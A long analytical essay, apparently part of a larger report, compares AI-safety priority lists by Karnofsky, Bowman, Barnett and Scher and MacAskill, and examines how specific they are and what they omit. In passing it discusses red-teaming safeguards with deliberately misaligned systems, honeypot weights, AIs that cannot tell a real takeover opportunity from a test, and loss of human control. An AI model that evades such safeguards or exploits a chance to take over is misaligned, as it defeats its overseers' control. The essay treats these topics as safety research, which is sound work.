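People can act on a list only if its items are specific. Granularity is how finely a list divides its items, from broad categories to tasks one team could begin. Karnofsky's playbook has four kinds of measure, and his earlier list has eleven questions. Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out 25 goals for an AI company. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400 research questions.

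A longer list isn't necessarily more detailed, because these lists differ in scope. Bowman's goals are for a single company, while Barnett and Scher's 400 questions concern governments, chip factories, spies and treaties. The questions also vary in how specific they are. One is how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, which companies use to train AI. An analyst could start researching that now. Another, much broader question is what is morally good for the universe.

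Karnofsky called his questions "actionable", mostly because good answers would show people what to do, though he also thought them vague and extremely hard to investigate. It is more useful to define the word more strictly and call an item actionable only if a particular person or team could begin work on it now and could later tell whether they had succeeded. By this standard, "a valid passport" isn't actionable for Ana, but getting the photograph is.

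### A checklist for one company

Sam Bowman, who leads a group of safety researchers at Anthropic, wrote a checklist that is his best guess at what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. It isn't company policy, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He counts AI as transformative once it could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

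The list has three chapters, divided by what the company's best models can do. In the first, "Preparation", they are not yet transformative. This chapter has 19 goals, from keeping up with the most advanced AI to getting ready for a pause. Several involve safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. In the second chapter the models begin to qualify as transformative and do much of the safety research themselves. It has six goals, one of which is to find a way of aligning systems far more capable than people. (Each of these two chapters also has a goal about the welfare of AI systems.)

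The third chapter, in which the models are broadly superhuman, has no goals. Bowman thinks that if the company hasn't solved the main safety problems by then, events will move too fast for it to recover from a serious mistake. AI systems will do any remaining research better than people could, and governments will probably have taken over most of the big decisions. If the company still has any of those decisions, he wants it to help hand them to institutions with the legitimacy and wisdom to make them, some of which may not exist yet.

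The items become less detailed the further off they are. Bowman names the kinds of test he expects to use as evidence that safeguards are robust, but he gives one paragraph to aligning a superhuman system, which is much harder. One critic compared the three chapters to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, who collect underpants and expect a profit but can't say what happens in between. That comparison is a little unfair, since there are six goals in the middle.

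A reader of *The Checklist* suggested a more definite end point for the company's work. The company would aim to build AIs that people could trust at least as much as they trust well-regarded humans, both in judgement and in alignment, and to have more than three years left before competition forced it to build anything substantially superhuman. The reader would therefore put much more effort into buying time. This end point is easier to recognise than "life after transformative AI", though someone would still have to decide how to test an AI's judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check.

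### How the policy behind the checklist changed

Many of Bowman's goals refer to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which come from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. In that policy, Anthropic committed to applying stricter safeguards if a model became able to do certain dangerous things. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the later levels largely undefined. Bowman expected the first transformative models to need ASL-4 and substantially superhuman ones to need ASL-5.

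Six weeks after the checklist appeared, Anthropic replaced many of the specific tests and controls in its Responsible Scaling Policy with more general requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below, although Bowman had wanted strong tests for ASL-4 to be ready by ASL-3. The version in force that May (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

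The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, but that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic therefore separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own plans now include a public roadmap of goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

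Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because the company found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the claims a developer should be able to support with a strong argument, such as that nobody will cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Bowman's goals mostly still make sense, and he wrote that he took them more seriously than the division into chapters. But a team that wanted to "meet the ASL-5 standard" would now have to decide for itself what that means.

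When a company rewrites a distant commitment as it comes closer, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just found the commitment inconvenient. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which ran the survey of 50 safety practices, thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

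One of Bowman's goals had been for Anthropic to prepare to pause, so that it could recover from the damage a pause would do to its finances and morale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Bowman's goal also covered pausing development.

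### Four hundred questions

Barnett and Scher are on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their agenda gives the team's views, not the institute's. They group most of their questions under four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | What happens | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | If the US president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, which legal powers would be relevant? |
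| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and gain control of AI worldwide | How would the project realise that its strategy was too dangerous? |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on much as they do today | What should governments be able to see of private AI development? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | How long would a country need to build a secret data centre? |

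They favour the halt and call the other three reckless. For now, they ask governments only to build the "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop if they choose to. They argue that even people who doubt AI will escape control should want this, because it would also help against terrorism. The halt itself would be global and might last decades, until researchers had good reason to believe AI development could resume safely. It would begin by dealing with any emergency, continue with a pause of months or years, and then become a long-term moratorium.

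The two researchers acknowledge that the halt has no close historical parallel. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but AI will be enormously useful before it has to stop, and dangerous AI work uses the same machines as harmless work. In their own judgement, the halt carries a medium risk of locking in a bad regime and a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control.

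They tried to make the questions fairly concrete, but say that many are still "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects". Labels mark questions that aren't yet concrete, questions that best suit the US government or AI developers, and questions that may have to wait. A star marks the most important questions, but with their sub-questions these make up about 40 percent of the total, or roughly 160, so a small research group would still have to choose among them.

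In November 2025 Scher, Barnett and two colleagues published a draft international agreement based on part of the agenda. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI and track the chips. The draft had to set definite limits, which the agenda could leave as open questions. It doesn't settle how to get the people in power to want an off switch, which the agenda calls the most difficult hurdle.

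### A test for well-scoped work

Karnofsky's 2022 list included a test for alignment research that is also useful for other items. The work should be likely to matter for the hardest and most important parts of the problem, and researchers should be able to learn it and contribute fairly directly, without adopting an unusual worldview or sharing others' unstated intuitions.

He thought very little research passed both halves. Much of the research that fitted well into academic and engineering traditions was aimed more at making AI impress its human judges, for commercial reasons, than at preventing a catastrophe. Other research was directly aimed at preventing one, but even very intelligent outsiders couldn't make sense of it. He knew that some people thought far more work qualified than he did. The disagreement mattered to funders, who could use fellowships, conferences and prizes to support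 anything that clearly passed.

Dividing an item more finely usually helps with the second half of the test but can easily hurt with the first. For example, Bowman wanted safeguards that would prevent serious harm even from a model that was trying to cause it. Researchers would test them by deliberately building small misaligned systems and seeing whether these got past the safeguards. Even an engineer who dismisses the worry can count how often the systems succeed. But safeguards that hold against a system of roughly human ability may fail against a much more capable one, and Bowman expected to need nearly perfect alignment by the end of his second chapter.

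Karnofsky suggested checking the first half by imagining that a line of research produces the best results anyone could reasonably hope for, then asking how confident you would be in deploying a very powerful AI whose safety depended mainly on those results. If you would not be very confident, the research may still be worth doing, but the list needs something else as well.

### From "information security" to a task

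Nearly every list includes protecting AI models from theft, at some level of detail. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Bowman divided security into levels by which attackers each would stop. ASL-3 would keep out ordinary bad actors and was fairly close to good industry practice. ASL-4 would stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and ASL-5 would stop those as well, probably through measures such as disconnecting machines from outside networks.

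Anthropic's public log of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes 17 security measures that the company planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. One was to remove permanent access to the weights and grant temporary access only after another employee had approved it. Another was to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The last row of the table below shows the access measure rewritten as a task for one team.

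| Item | What the detail adds | What one now has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | A field to fund and hire for | It is better if the AI stays with whoever has it now |
| Keep model weights from being stolen | A particular thing to protect | A thief couldn't do nearly as well with the ideas behind the model |
| Meet ASL-3, then ASL-4, then ASL-5 | Which attackers to stop, and when | These are the right attackers, and danger grows with ability as expected |
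| Control who can reach the weights | A measure that is either in place or not | Thieves would come in through employees' access |
| By the end of the quarter, make every permission to read the weights expire within a day and need a colleague's approval | Something one team can start this afternoon | Colleagues will refuse bad requests, and nobody can get round the approval software |

The assumption in the first row fails in one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, even though it sounds too obvious to write down. If rival countries keep each other in check by threatening sabotage, security has to keep terrorists out while leaving governments able to see and damage each other's projects. Perfect security would remove the check, so Barnett and Scher ask which kinds of security might be harmful. Someone with only "information security" on their list is unlikely to think of that question.

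In the second row, Bowman dealt with the assumption by giving algorithmic secrets (discoveries about how to build better models) their own goal. Such a discovery may fit into a few sentences, so an employee who leaves will remember it, and no control on the weights helps with that.

The set of attackers in the third row has already changed. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. This may well be right, but it made "meet ASL-3" an easier requirement on any list that already included it, even though the wording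 stayed the same.

Finishing the task in the last row also falls short of the goal in the second row, because it closes only one route to the weights. A thief who finds that route closed may try harder at the others.

A company may be unable to do the tasks at the top of the scale. SL5, one of the research organisation RAND's own security levels, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers in the world. Anthropic's post on the 2026 rewrite quotes RAND's view that this is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Barnett and Scher assign the question of how to reach SL5 to governments and developers. For anyone else, the most useful item might be to find out how long reaching SL5 would take and which work has to start early.

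### Too coarse, too fine and when to stop

According to Bowman, company commitments that are much too vague earn less trust and set a poor example for other companies. If the commitments are much too detailed early on, the company may misjudge where the important work will be and commit itself to "needless costly busywork".

He also proposed the LeCun Test, presumably named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of extinction. Suppose another company adopts the policy and puts someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, that company will still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone can see.

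A requirement to make a "strong argument" does badly on this test, because the sceptic would find a reassuring argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that developers may differ a great deal on what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide. In 2024, Bowman already thought that, of the safety problems Anthropic couldn't directly solve, the most urgent was the lack of widely trusted outside organisations to judge safety cases. A coarse item needs a good judge to work, so finding one becomes another item on the list.

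Excessive detail caused smaller but well-documented problems. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin in its tests, but its methods weren't good enough to measure it. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, and dropped the sixfold figure.

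Exact wording can also hide a mistake for some time. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress caused by automated research. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for growth of 9², or 81 times, though a reader might easily think of 18. Some readers instead thought the threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

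Even a clear threshold is no use if the evidence arrives too late. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

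A reasonable rule from these cases is to keep dividing an item until a particular team could start on it with what they have, and someone outside the team could tell, in time for the decision that depends on it, whether they had succeeded. Division should stop earlier if the next step would mean guessing at something people will know much better by the next review. In that case, the list should include the guess and the date of the review. The broader item should stay on the list above the task, so that people can see if the task no longer contributes to it.

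A goal from Anthropic's roadmap comes close to satisfying the rule. In February 2026 the company committed to building an internal method of finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027 the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic said how it would measure success and that it was moderately confident of achieving it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal in October with an automated system. But the company graded itself, and a comparison with bounty hunters can't show whether it met the broader aim of staying ahead of more sophisticated attackers.

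Another goal on the roadmap was to launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic had done so by 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the new policy. A team could start on that item and an outsider could check it, but launching a project does not by itself improve security. Anthropic replaced the item with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which is what a broad item should lead to.

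The rule needs an exception for work that takes longer than the warning people will get. Bowman pointed out that the strictest safeguards could take a long time to put in place, and that tests for the next level would seem premature when researchers had to begin them. If a secure enough data centre takes three years to build and a company expects one year's notice that it needs one, the company has to start building two years before it knows. It will have to guess at the details and accept some wasted work.

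## What the lists leave out, and why gaps are hard to see

A list covers only what somebody thought of and decided to include, however finely it is divided. An omission is something that matters to the end state but is missing from the list, whether by choice or by oversight. Omissions are harder to judge than listed items because readers have to identify them on their own first.

### Excluded, dropped or never noticed

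Authors exclude some topics by setting a scope. The title of Karnofsky's playbook ends with "(focused on misaligned AI)", so he did not simply overlook threats such as a coup by people with perfectly obedient AIs when he proposed nothing against them. He told one commenter that he chose this focus because readers of the forum tended to concentrate heavily on misalignment, and that he had argued elsewhere against making it the only concern.

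Authors consider other topics and then drop them. One reader thought the playbook neglected ways of slowing the race between AI companies, and suggested adversarial public campaigns like those of animal welfare activists. Karnofsky replied that it didn't seem feasible for the world to clamp down on AI unconditionally, so he had concentrated on rules that stop a system unless its developer can show it is safe. He later granted that an adversarial movement might do some good, partly just by buying time. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered including their story about one actor's decisive step but left it out. In both cases, they explained the omission because a reader raised the subject.

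Nobody can point to a topic that everyone is currently missing, but people sometimes describe one they used to miss. The four-layer list, for instance, came to include a society hardened against attack only after its writer noticed that letting individuals control AI would also help terrorists.

The right response to a gap depends on why the topic is missing. If an author left it out because it was outside the list's scope, someone should check that another list covers it. If the author considered the topic and dropped it, the reason may be wrong or may no longer hold. For example, Karnofsky thought an unconditional clampdown was infeasible in 2023, but two years later Barnett and Scher built a research agenda around a global halt. If nobody noticed the topic, there is no reasoning to check, so people have to search for what is missing.

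All of these omissions look the same on the page. *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, the appendix to Karnofsky's 2022 list, contains a rare exception. A set of sub-questions about which intermediate outcomes to hope for ends with the placeholder "[luke add more?]", presumably meant for Luke Muehlhauser. The placeholder looks like an editing slip, but it usefully shows that the author suspected there was more to find.

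### Digital minds

Karnofsky asked in the 2022 appendix who should have the right to create digital people and how voting should work once they exist. His playbook a year later didn't mention them. Since he already knew about the subject, he most likely left it out because the playbook was about alignment, and a perfectly aligned AI may still lead a miserable life.

But the scope doesn't cleanly separate the two subjects. Karnofsky hoped that a huge number of roughly human-level AIs would work as automated alignment researchers. He also hoped training would leave them unable to tell a real chance to take over from a fake one. If these AIs have interests, developers would be confining, deceiving and putting to work an enormous population. A developer that let its AIs refuse work might get much less safety research out of them, so their treatment also affects the plan for misalignment. Bowman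 evidently thought the subject belonged on a safety list, since his checklist includes it.

The label "digital minds" also covers more than one question. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, proposed a much longer list of priorities for the movement, with the welfare of AIs listed separately from their economic and political rights. A society could provide for either without the other, for example by treating its AIs kindly but giving them no vote. Karnofsky's 2022 questions concern rights, and he didn't ask how anyone would find out whether an AI can suffer. Someone who checked his list for "digital minds" would find the topic and could easily miss that welfare was absent.

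### How good would a future with aligned AI be?

On 3 March 2022, a reader posting as Mauricio suggested adding to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* the question of how good the future will be, assuming that transformative AI will be aligned.

Mauricio thought that people disagreed widely about this and that the answer mattered for strategy. Some expect an amazing future. They think AI will serve people who would have good values if they reflected, and that AI will help those people to deliberate and cooperate. If they are right, the community can concentrate on alignment. Others expect AI to serve people with poor values, or expect competition to wear good values away. If they are right, a large share of the effort should go into better institutions, into cooperation, or into helping particular organisations or people to lead. (Mauricio later added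 a note saying that the question might lump together several that are better kept apart.)

Karnofsky had come close to asking this. He wanted to know how to value a range of long-run outcomes, from a near-perfect world to one run by misaligned AI. In between were "middling" worlds, such as a very large civilisation whose leaders don't reflect much, or a small utopia that a misaligned AI leaves people to enjoy. But a funder who knows how much each outcome is worth still doesn't know how likely each one is once AI is aligned.

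The missing question, how good an aligned future would be, can change which programme is the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future with misaligned AI is worth nothing and that there is a 50 percent chance AI will be aligned. One programme raises that chance to 55 percent. Another raises the value of an aligned future by 5 points out of 100, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. If aligned futures are worth 90 points on average, the alignment programme is better, with an expected gain of 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points, but if they are worth only 30, its gain falls to 1.5 points and the other programme is better.

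There is some reason to expect the lower figure. An aligned AI would follow the intentions of companies that mostly intend to sell services. These companies can easily collect examples of good emails and working code to train a system on, but they have no comparable examples of a just society and would earn much less from producing one. The essay *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* also questions whether a future in which some humans control the most powerful AI will be great. It mentions problems that would remain in the very long run, such as enforcing norms across galactic distances.

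### Technology that outruns wisdom

Wei Dai raised the other objection in a comment on the playbook. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. Dai wrote that the playbook did not address the possibility that AI would advance technology faster than people become wise enough to use it. Dai proposed research on making future AIs better at philosophy, and thought this would help with other AI risks that together outweighed misalignment.

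Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern, said he had limited the playbook to misalignment, and thought that adapted versions of his four plays might help. That reply deals with only part of the objection, because Dai had also given an example about misalignment. In it, developers have safe AIs of roughly human ability, but these are much better at making AI more powerful than at the next round of alignment research or at helping people coordinate, so their successors might not be safe.

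Suppose that without AI's help, the next dangerous kind of system is 36 months away and the research needed to make it safe will take 24, so researchers finish a year early. If AI makes work on the dangerous system ten times faster and the safety research three times faster, the system arrives after 3.6 months and the safety research takes 8. The safety research then finishes more than four months too late, even though it sped up too.

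Another reader doubted that philosophy was the problem, arguing that wars and crime come from people competing for limited resources, or believing that they are, so the solution is to increase the supply. Dai replied that Russia and Ukraine both have shrinking populations and plenty of natural resources, and that the risk of war between the United States, China and Taiwan is higher than in 1980, even though they all gain from trading with one another and now trade much more. The other reader conceded that prosperity doesn't guarantee peace. The examples support Dai's claim that ideas cause wars, but they are weaker evidence that better philosophy would prevent wars, since a ruler who wants national greatness may not care whether the arguments for it are sound.

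The objection therefore points to a gap within the playbook's own scope. The plays may not fill it by themselves, because more alignment research is useful only if it keeps pace.

### Should anyone look for entirely new priorities?

Some effective altruists thought that the most creative researchers shouldn't work on known questions at all. They should search for "Cause X", meaning an undiscovered cause more important than all the current ones, or for "crucial considerations", meaning arguments that would overturn what people had concluded so far. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky argued against this. His case rests on four premises:

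1. The movement found its most important ideas very early, and perhaps found all of them then. *Astronomical Waste*, for instance, appeared in 2003, four years before GiveWell existed and eight years before effective altruism had a name.
2. More than a decade had passed without another revolutionary idea, even though the people who had the first ones were still around. That suggests the easy discoveries are gone.
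3. If transformative AI is more likely than not this century, getting through it safely is a good way to tackle almost any other problem, because a wiser and more powerful civilisation can then solve it. Karnofsky compared this to being in mortal danger, when escaping is the right goal whatever you might learn later about how to live.
4. People who work on the listed questions may come across new considerations anyway.

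He concluded that at least some of his questions were more valuable in expectation than the search, but he conceded that nobody could rule out that the search, done well, was the most valuable activity.

MacAskill's later proposal offers a partial test. By his account, effective altruists mainly choose between five areas: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work on the movement itself. He adds 11, for a total of 16. Seven of the additions already appear, at least in passing, in Karnofsky's 2022 list or its appendix: AI welfare, AI rights, persuasion by AI, coups, space governance, outcomes with vast suffering, and macrostrategy (roughly the big-picture research Karnofsky was asking for). The other four have little or no precedent there: the character of AIs, using AI to improve reasoning and coordination, preserving democracy, and gradual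 disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit without a takeover.

This count is rough, but it fits the second premise fairly well, since most of the additions were topics that somebody had already written down. The premise could still mislead people, because writing a topic down is very different from working on it. Karnofsky gave persuasion one sentence in the appendix, as an example of what an early AI might do. Three years later, MacAskill described the supply of people trained for many of the new areas as almost nonexistent.

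The lack of discoveries is also weak evidence if few people were searching. Suppose ten full-time searchers would make two revolutionary discoveries per decade on average, at random times. They would have about a 14 percent chance (e⁻²) of finding none in a decade, so an empty decade would strongly suggest that little was left to find. One searcher would average 0.2 discoveries and have about an 82 percent chance (e⁻⁰·²) of finding none. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that very few people were trying to work out which new areas to take on, though Karnofsky's decade may have had more searchers.

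The third premise is the most doubtful. It holds for problems that can wait, such as the possible suffering of electrons, one of Karnofsky's examples. It doesn't hold for a coup during the transition, or for a vast population of digital minds that companies create before anyone has settled how to treat them. More generally, a problem can't be left until later if the way people get through the transition settles it for good. The premise also assumes that people will come out of the transition wiser, which Dai doubts.

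The fourth premise has the best support. For example, Karnofsky's exercise with imagined situations helped prompt an earlier post on careers in information security. Mauricio's question likewise came from reading the list.

The four premises concern causes that might outrank AI. Even if all four hold, they give no reason to stop checking whether a list about AI is missing something.

### Comparing the lists

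Others extended the lists before MacAskill. In January 2024 Lukas Finnveden published *Project ideas for making transformative AI go well, other than by working on alignment*, which has five headings: governance during explosive technological growth, epistemics (how well people and institutions form beliefs), the sentience and rights of digital minds, backup plans in case AI is misaligned, and cooperative AI.

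The table below compares three lists on six topics. "Present" means the author made the topic an item or asked a question about it. "Mentioned" means it appears only as an example or as part of something else. The 2022 column includes the appendix.

| Topic | Karnofsky's questions, 2022 | Karnofsky's playbook, 2023 | MacAskill's menu, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Mentioned (coups using AI-controlled robots) | Absent | Present (coups, preserving democracy) |
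| AI welfare | Present, but only as rights | Absent | Present |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Damage to public reasoning | Mentioned (AIs that manipulate people at scale) | Absent | Present |
| Misuse | Mentioned (AI in "the wrong hands") | Mentioned (theft by a government) | Mentioned (biological risks) |
| Verification of agreements | Mentioned (whether coordination can be enforceable) | Present, as auditing and monitoring | Absent |

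The four absences in the playbook column are to be expected from the playbook's title. The last row is more surprising. MacAskill's menu is the broadest of the three, but it omits checking whether companies or countries keep their promises. Anyone who replaced an old list with the newest one would lose that topic. Barnett and Scher give it a great deal of attention because their halt depends on it.

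MacAskill might reply that verification belongs under "AI safety", one of his 16 areas, and he calls the menu illustrative, not exhaustive. Broad headings make it debatable whether many topics are missing. Karnofsky told the reader who wanted public campaigns that he had meant to include them under "standards and monitoring", but a funder who read only that heading might never have thought of paying for a protest.

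People already discuss all six rows of the table, so it can't reveal a topic that everyone has missed. MacAskill mentions a topic that has no row. He thinks people who work on global development should ask how to structure the transition so that it benefits the world's poor as much as possible. He gives this as an example of how AI changes older causes, and neither he nor Karnofsky listed it separately.

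### The car that wouldn't start

Psychologists have tested how well people notice missing branches in a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into categories. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

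People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39 percent. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have assigned about 46.8 percent (7.8 + 39) to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 percent. A further group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, should have assigned 61.1 percent but assigned 22.7 percent. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

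Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported a similar result in 1988 with hospitality managers who judged why restaurants fail. That same year, Hirt and Castellan offered a partly different explanation. When a branch is missing, people may stretch the remaining ones to cover its contents, for example by counting a flat battery as an ignition problem. In that case they haven't entirely forgotten the missing causes, but their estimates for the remaining branches are still too high, and someone who used them to order spare parts would buy the wrong ones.

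Two other results from *Fault trees* are relevant to AI lists. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgements, so a reader of Barnett and Scher's 400 questions may be no more alert to what is missing than a reader of Karnofsky's 11. People also judged a branch more important when it was split into two, so an author can influence a funder unintentionally by dividing an item. For example, MacAskill's menu has separate entries for coups and for preserving democracy, which together may get more weight than a single entry on concentrated power would.

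The comparison with AI has limits. Mechanics can count how often cars fail for each reason, but nobody has a record of AI transitions to count. The participants also received a finished tree, and people who build their own may think harder about what it leaves out. Still, if people who have owned cars for years don't notice that the battery is missing, it would be surprising if they reliably noticed a gap in a list about a situation that has never happened.

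### Other reasons that gaps stay hidden

People who read a list often share its author's concerns. Karnofsky wrote about misalignment for people who already cared about it, so those best placed to object that he had left out democracy, for example, probably weren't among his readers.

Much of the relevant discussion is also private. MacAskill writes that most of the analysis by effective altruists happens in person, in private Slack channels or in shared documents. An outsider who finds nothing published about a topic can't tell whether nobody has considered it or many people have rejected it for a good reason. The outsider may waste months repeating their work, or assume that experts have dealt with a question they never discussed.

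Reputation can also keep a topic off a list, as it did with Hobbhahn and colleagues' missing story. MacAskill complains that after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, many effective altruists began to ask whether ideas were good for the movement's image before asking whether they were true. Career incentives have a similar effect. He estimates that a technical safety researcher at some companies can start at about $1 million a year, including equity. Someone who runs public campaigns earns far less and attracts more hatred.

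Dai calls the extreme case "illegible problems", which Forethought summarizes as crucially important issues that almost nobody is considering. Their importance doesn't help people find them, because a problem has to be fairly easy to explain before anyone will fund work on it.

### How to look for missing items

The easiest check is for authors to record what they excluded, why, and when. Karnofsky could have answered most questions about the playbook's omissions in three lines: digital minds and coups are out of scope, an unconditional clampdown looks infeasible in 2023, and public campaigns are covered under standards. A reader in 2026 could then see which reasons needed another look.

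Working from several end states also helps, as the earlier exercise with three starting points showed. A fourth worth adding is a future in which people fail to keep AI under human control. Nearly every list assumes that they should keep it and doesn't consider what else would matter if they failed. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that other things are worth fighting for even then, and that they may matter almost as much. One question is what AIs should be like if they are going to be in charge, including whether they would keep agreements and avoid cruelty. People who work backwards from "no AI takeover" won't reach such questions, because that end state rules out the situation in which they arise.

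Critics can also add branches, but they should write their own before seeing the list. The fault-tree results suggest that a ready-made list makes its own gaps harder to notice. Rethink Priorities' survey instead presented respondents with ready-made goals.

Independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many requirements are still missing. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one person lists 12 requirements, another lists 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain. The method assumes that the two people think independently and that all items are equally easy to find. If they have read the same essays, they might share 9 items. The estimate would then be about 13, the same number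 they have found, and they would wrongly conclude that the list was complete. The estimate is also too low when some items are harder to find than others, so it is better treated as a minimum.

Not every critic needs long experience of the institutions involved. Mauricio had also asked how useful it was to have worked in government or at an AI company before tackling such questions. Karnofsky replied that some exposure was important but could come from talking to insiders, and that several years inside probably weren't necessary. A conversation may be enough to find gaps, since an official who has watched a ministry approve a new inspection system can quickly point out that the list leaves out the time needed to secure a budget.

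Involving more people doesn't always uncover new branches. A commenter on the 2022 list proposed breaking its questions into smaller ones and sharing them out. The commenter had done this before with a single question, using three layers of six (6 × 6 × 6) to produce 216 small questions, one for each participant. This could produce a lot of useful work, but every small question comes from the original one, so the participants could answer them all without noticing that the list should have included another question alongside the original.

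Publishing a broad, imperfect attempt might do more to reveal gaps. Karnofsky defended reports that address a large question directly and skip many steps, such as the "biological anchors" report on when transformative AI will arrive. Other researchers have since written about many of the things it handled badly, which they could do because the report showed where each piece was supposed to fit. A narrow report can be correct throughout and still not show which related questions it leaves out.

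Adding an item to a list doesn't mean anybody should start work on it. MacAskill warns that his new areas lack the organisations and fellowships that would make them easy to join, and he expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch later. If a topic could become urgent within a year, the list should also include whatever has to exist before those people can switch.

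## Whether the lists and their gaps changed later priorities

Leaving an item off a list does harm only if people would have acted on it, and people ignore most of what they read. Karnofsky's lists are now old enough to compare with what happened later. Several of the things he asked for in 2022 and 2023 have since gained staff and deadlines, but so have some he left out.

### Three explanations for a match

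When a topic appears on a list and later attracts money, the author may have predicted the change, the list may have caused it, or something else may have led to both the listing and the funding. Suppose a travel writer recommends Lisbon in January and the city is full by June. The writer may have spotted a trend that would have continued anyway. Some visitors may have booked because of the article. Or an airline may have opened a cheap route in December, which prompted both the article and the bookings.

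OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine months after Karnofsky's questions and about six months before his playbook. Politicians, companies and funders then began to give AI more attention, so almost any AI topic already on a list was likely to grow, even if the list had no influence.

A list can't have caused funding that came before it, and it may have had no effect on funding that came after. A citation shows that somebody knew of the list, but people often cite things they already agreed with. A funder's stated reason or a founder's account is better evidence, particularly if it includes what they would have done without the list. Such accounts still need some caution, because people remember their decisions as neater than they were and grantees have good reason to flatter a funder.

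One can also compare listed topics with similar ones that nobody listed. If the listed topics grew from 10 full-time researchers to 40 while the unlisted ones grew from 5 to 20, the listed topics grew no faster, since both quadrupled. If the unlisted topics had only doubled, the listed ones would have reached 20 at that rate, and something else would have to explain the other 20 researchers. Karnofsky's *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* provides a partial baseline, since it asks who was working on the questions in early 2022, and somebody could repeat those counts.

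Some matches also happen by chance. If five of ten plausible topics will grow and somebody lists four of the ten at random, the chance that at least three of the four will grow is about 26 percent (55 of the 210 possible lists).

### What the 2022 questions demonstrably led to

The best-documented effect, a modest one, is that other collections of research questions pointed to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. Someone from 80,000 Hours commented under it that the organisation would link to it. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* now has a note from February 2022 that links to the questions and calls them particularly high impact. *A central directory for open research questions* also includes them. These links made the questions easier to find, but they aren't evidence that anyone tried to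 answer one.

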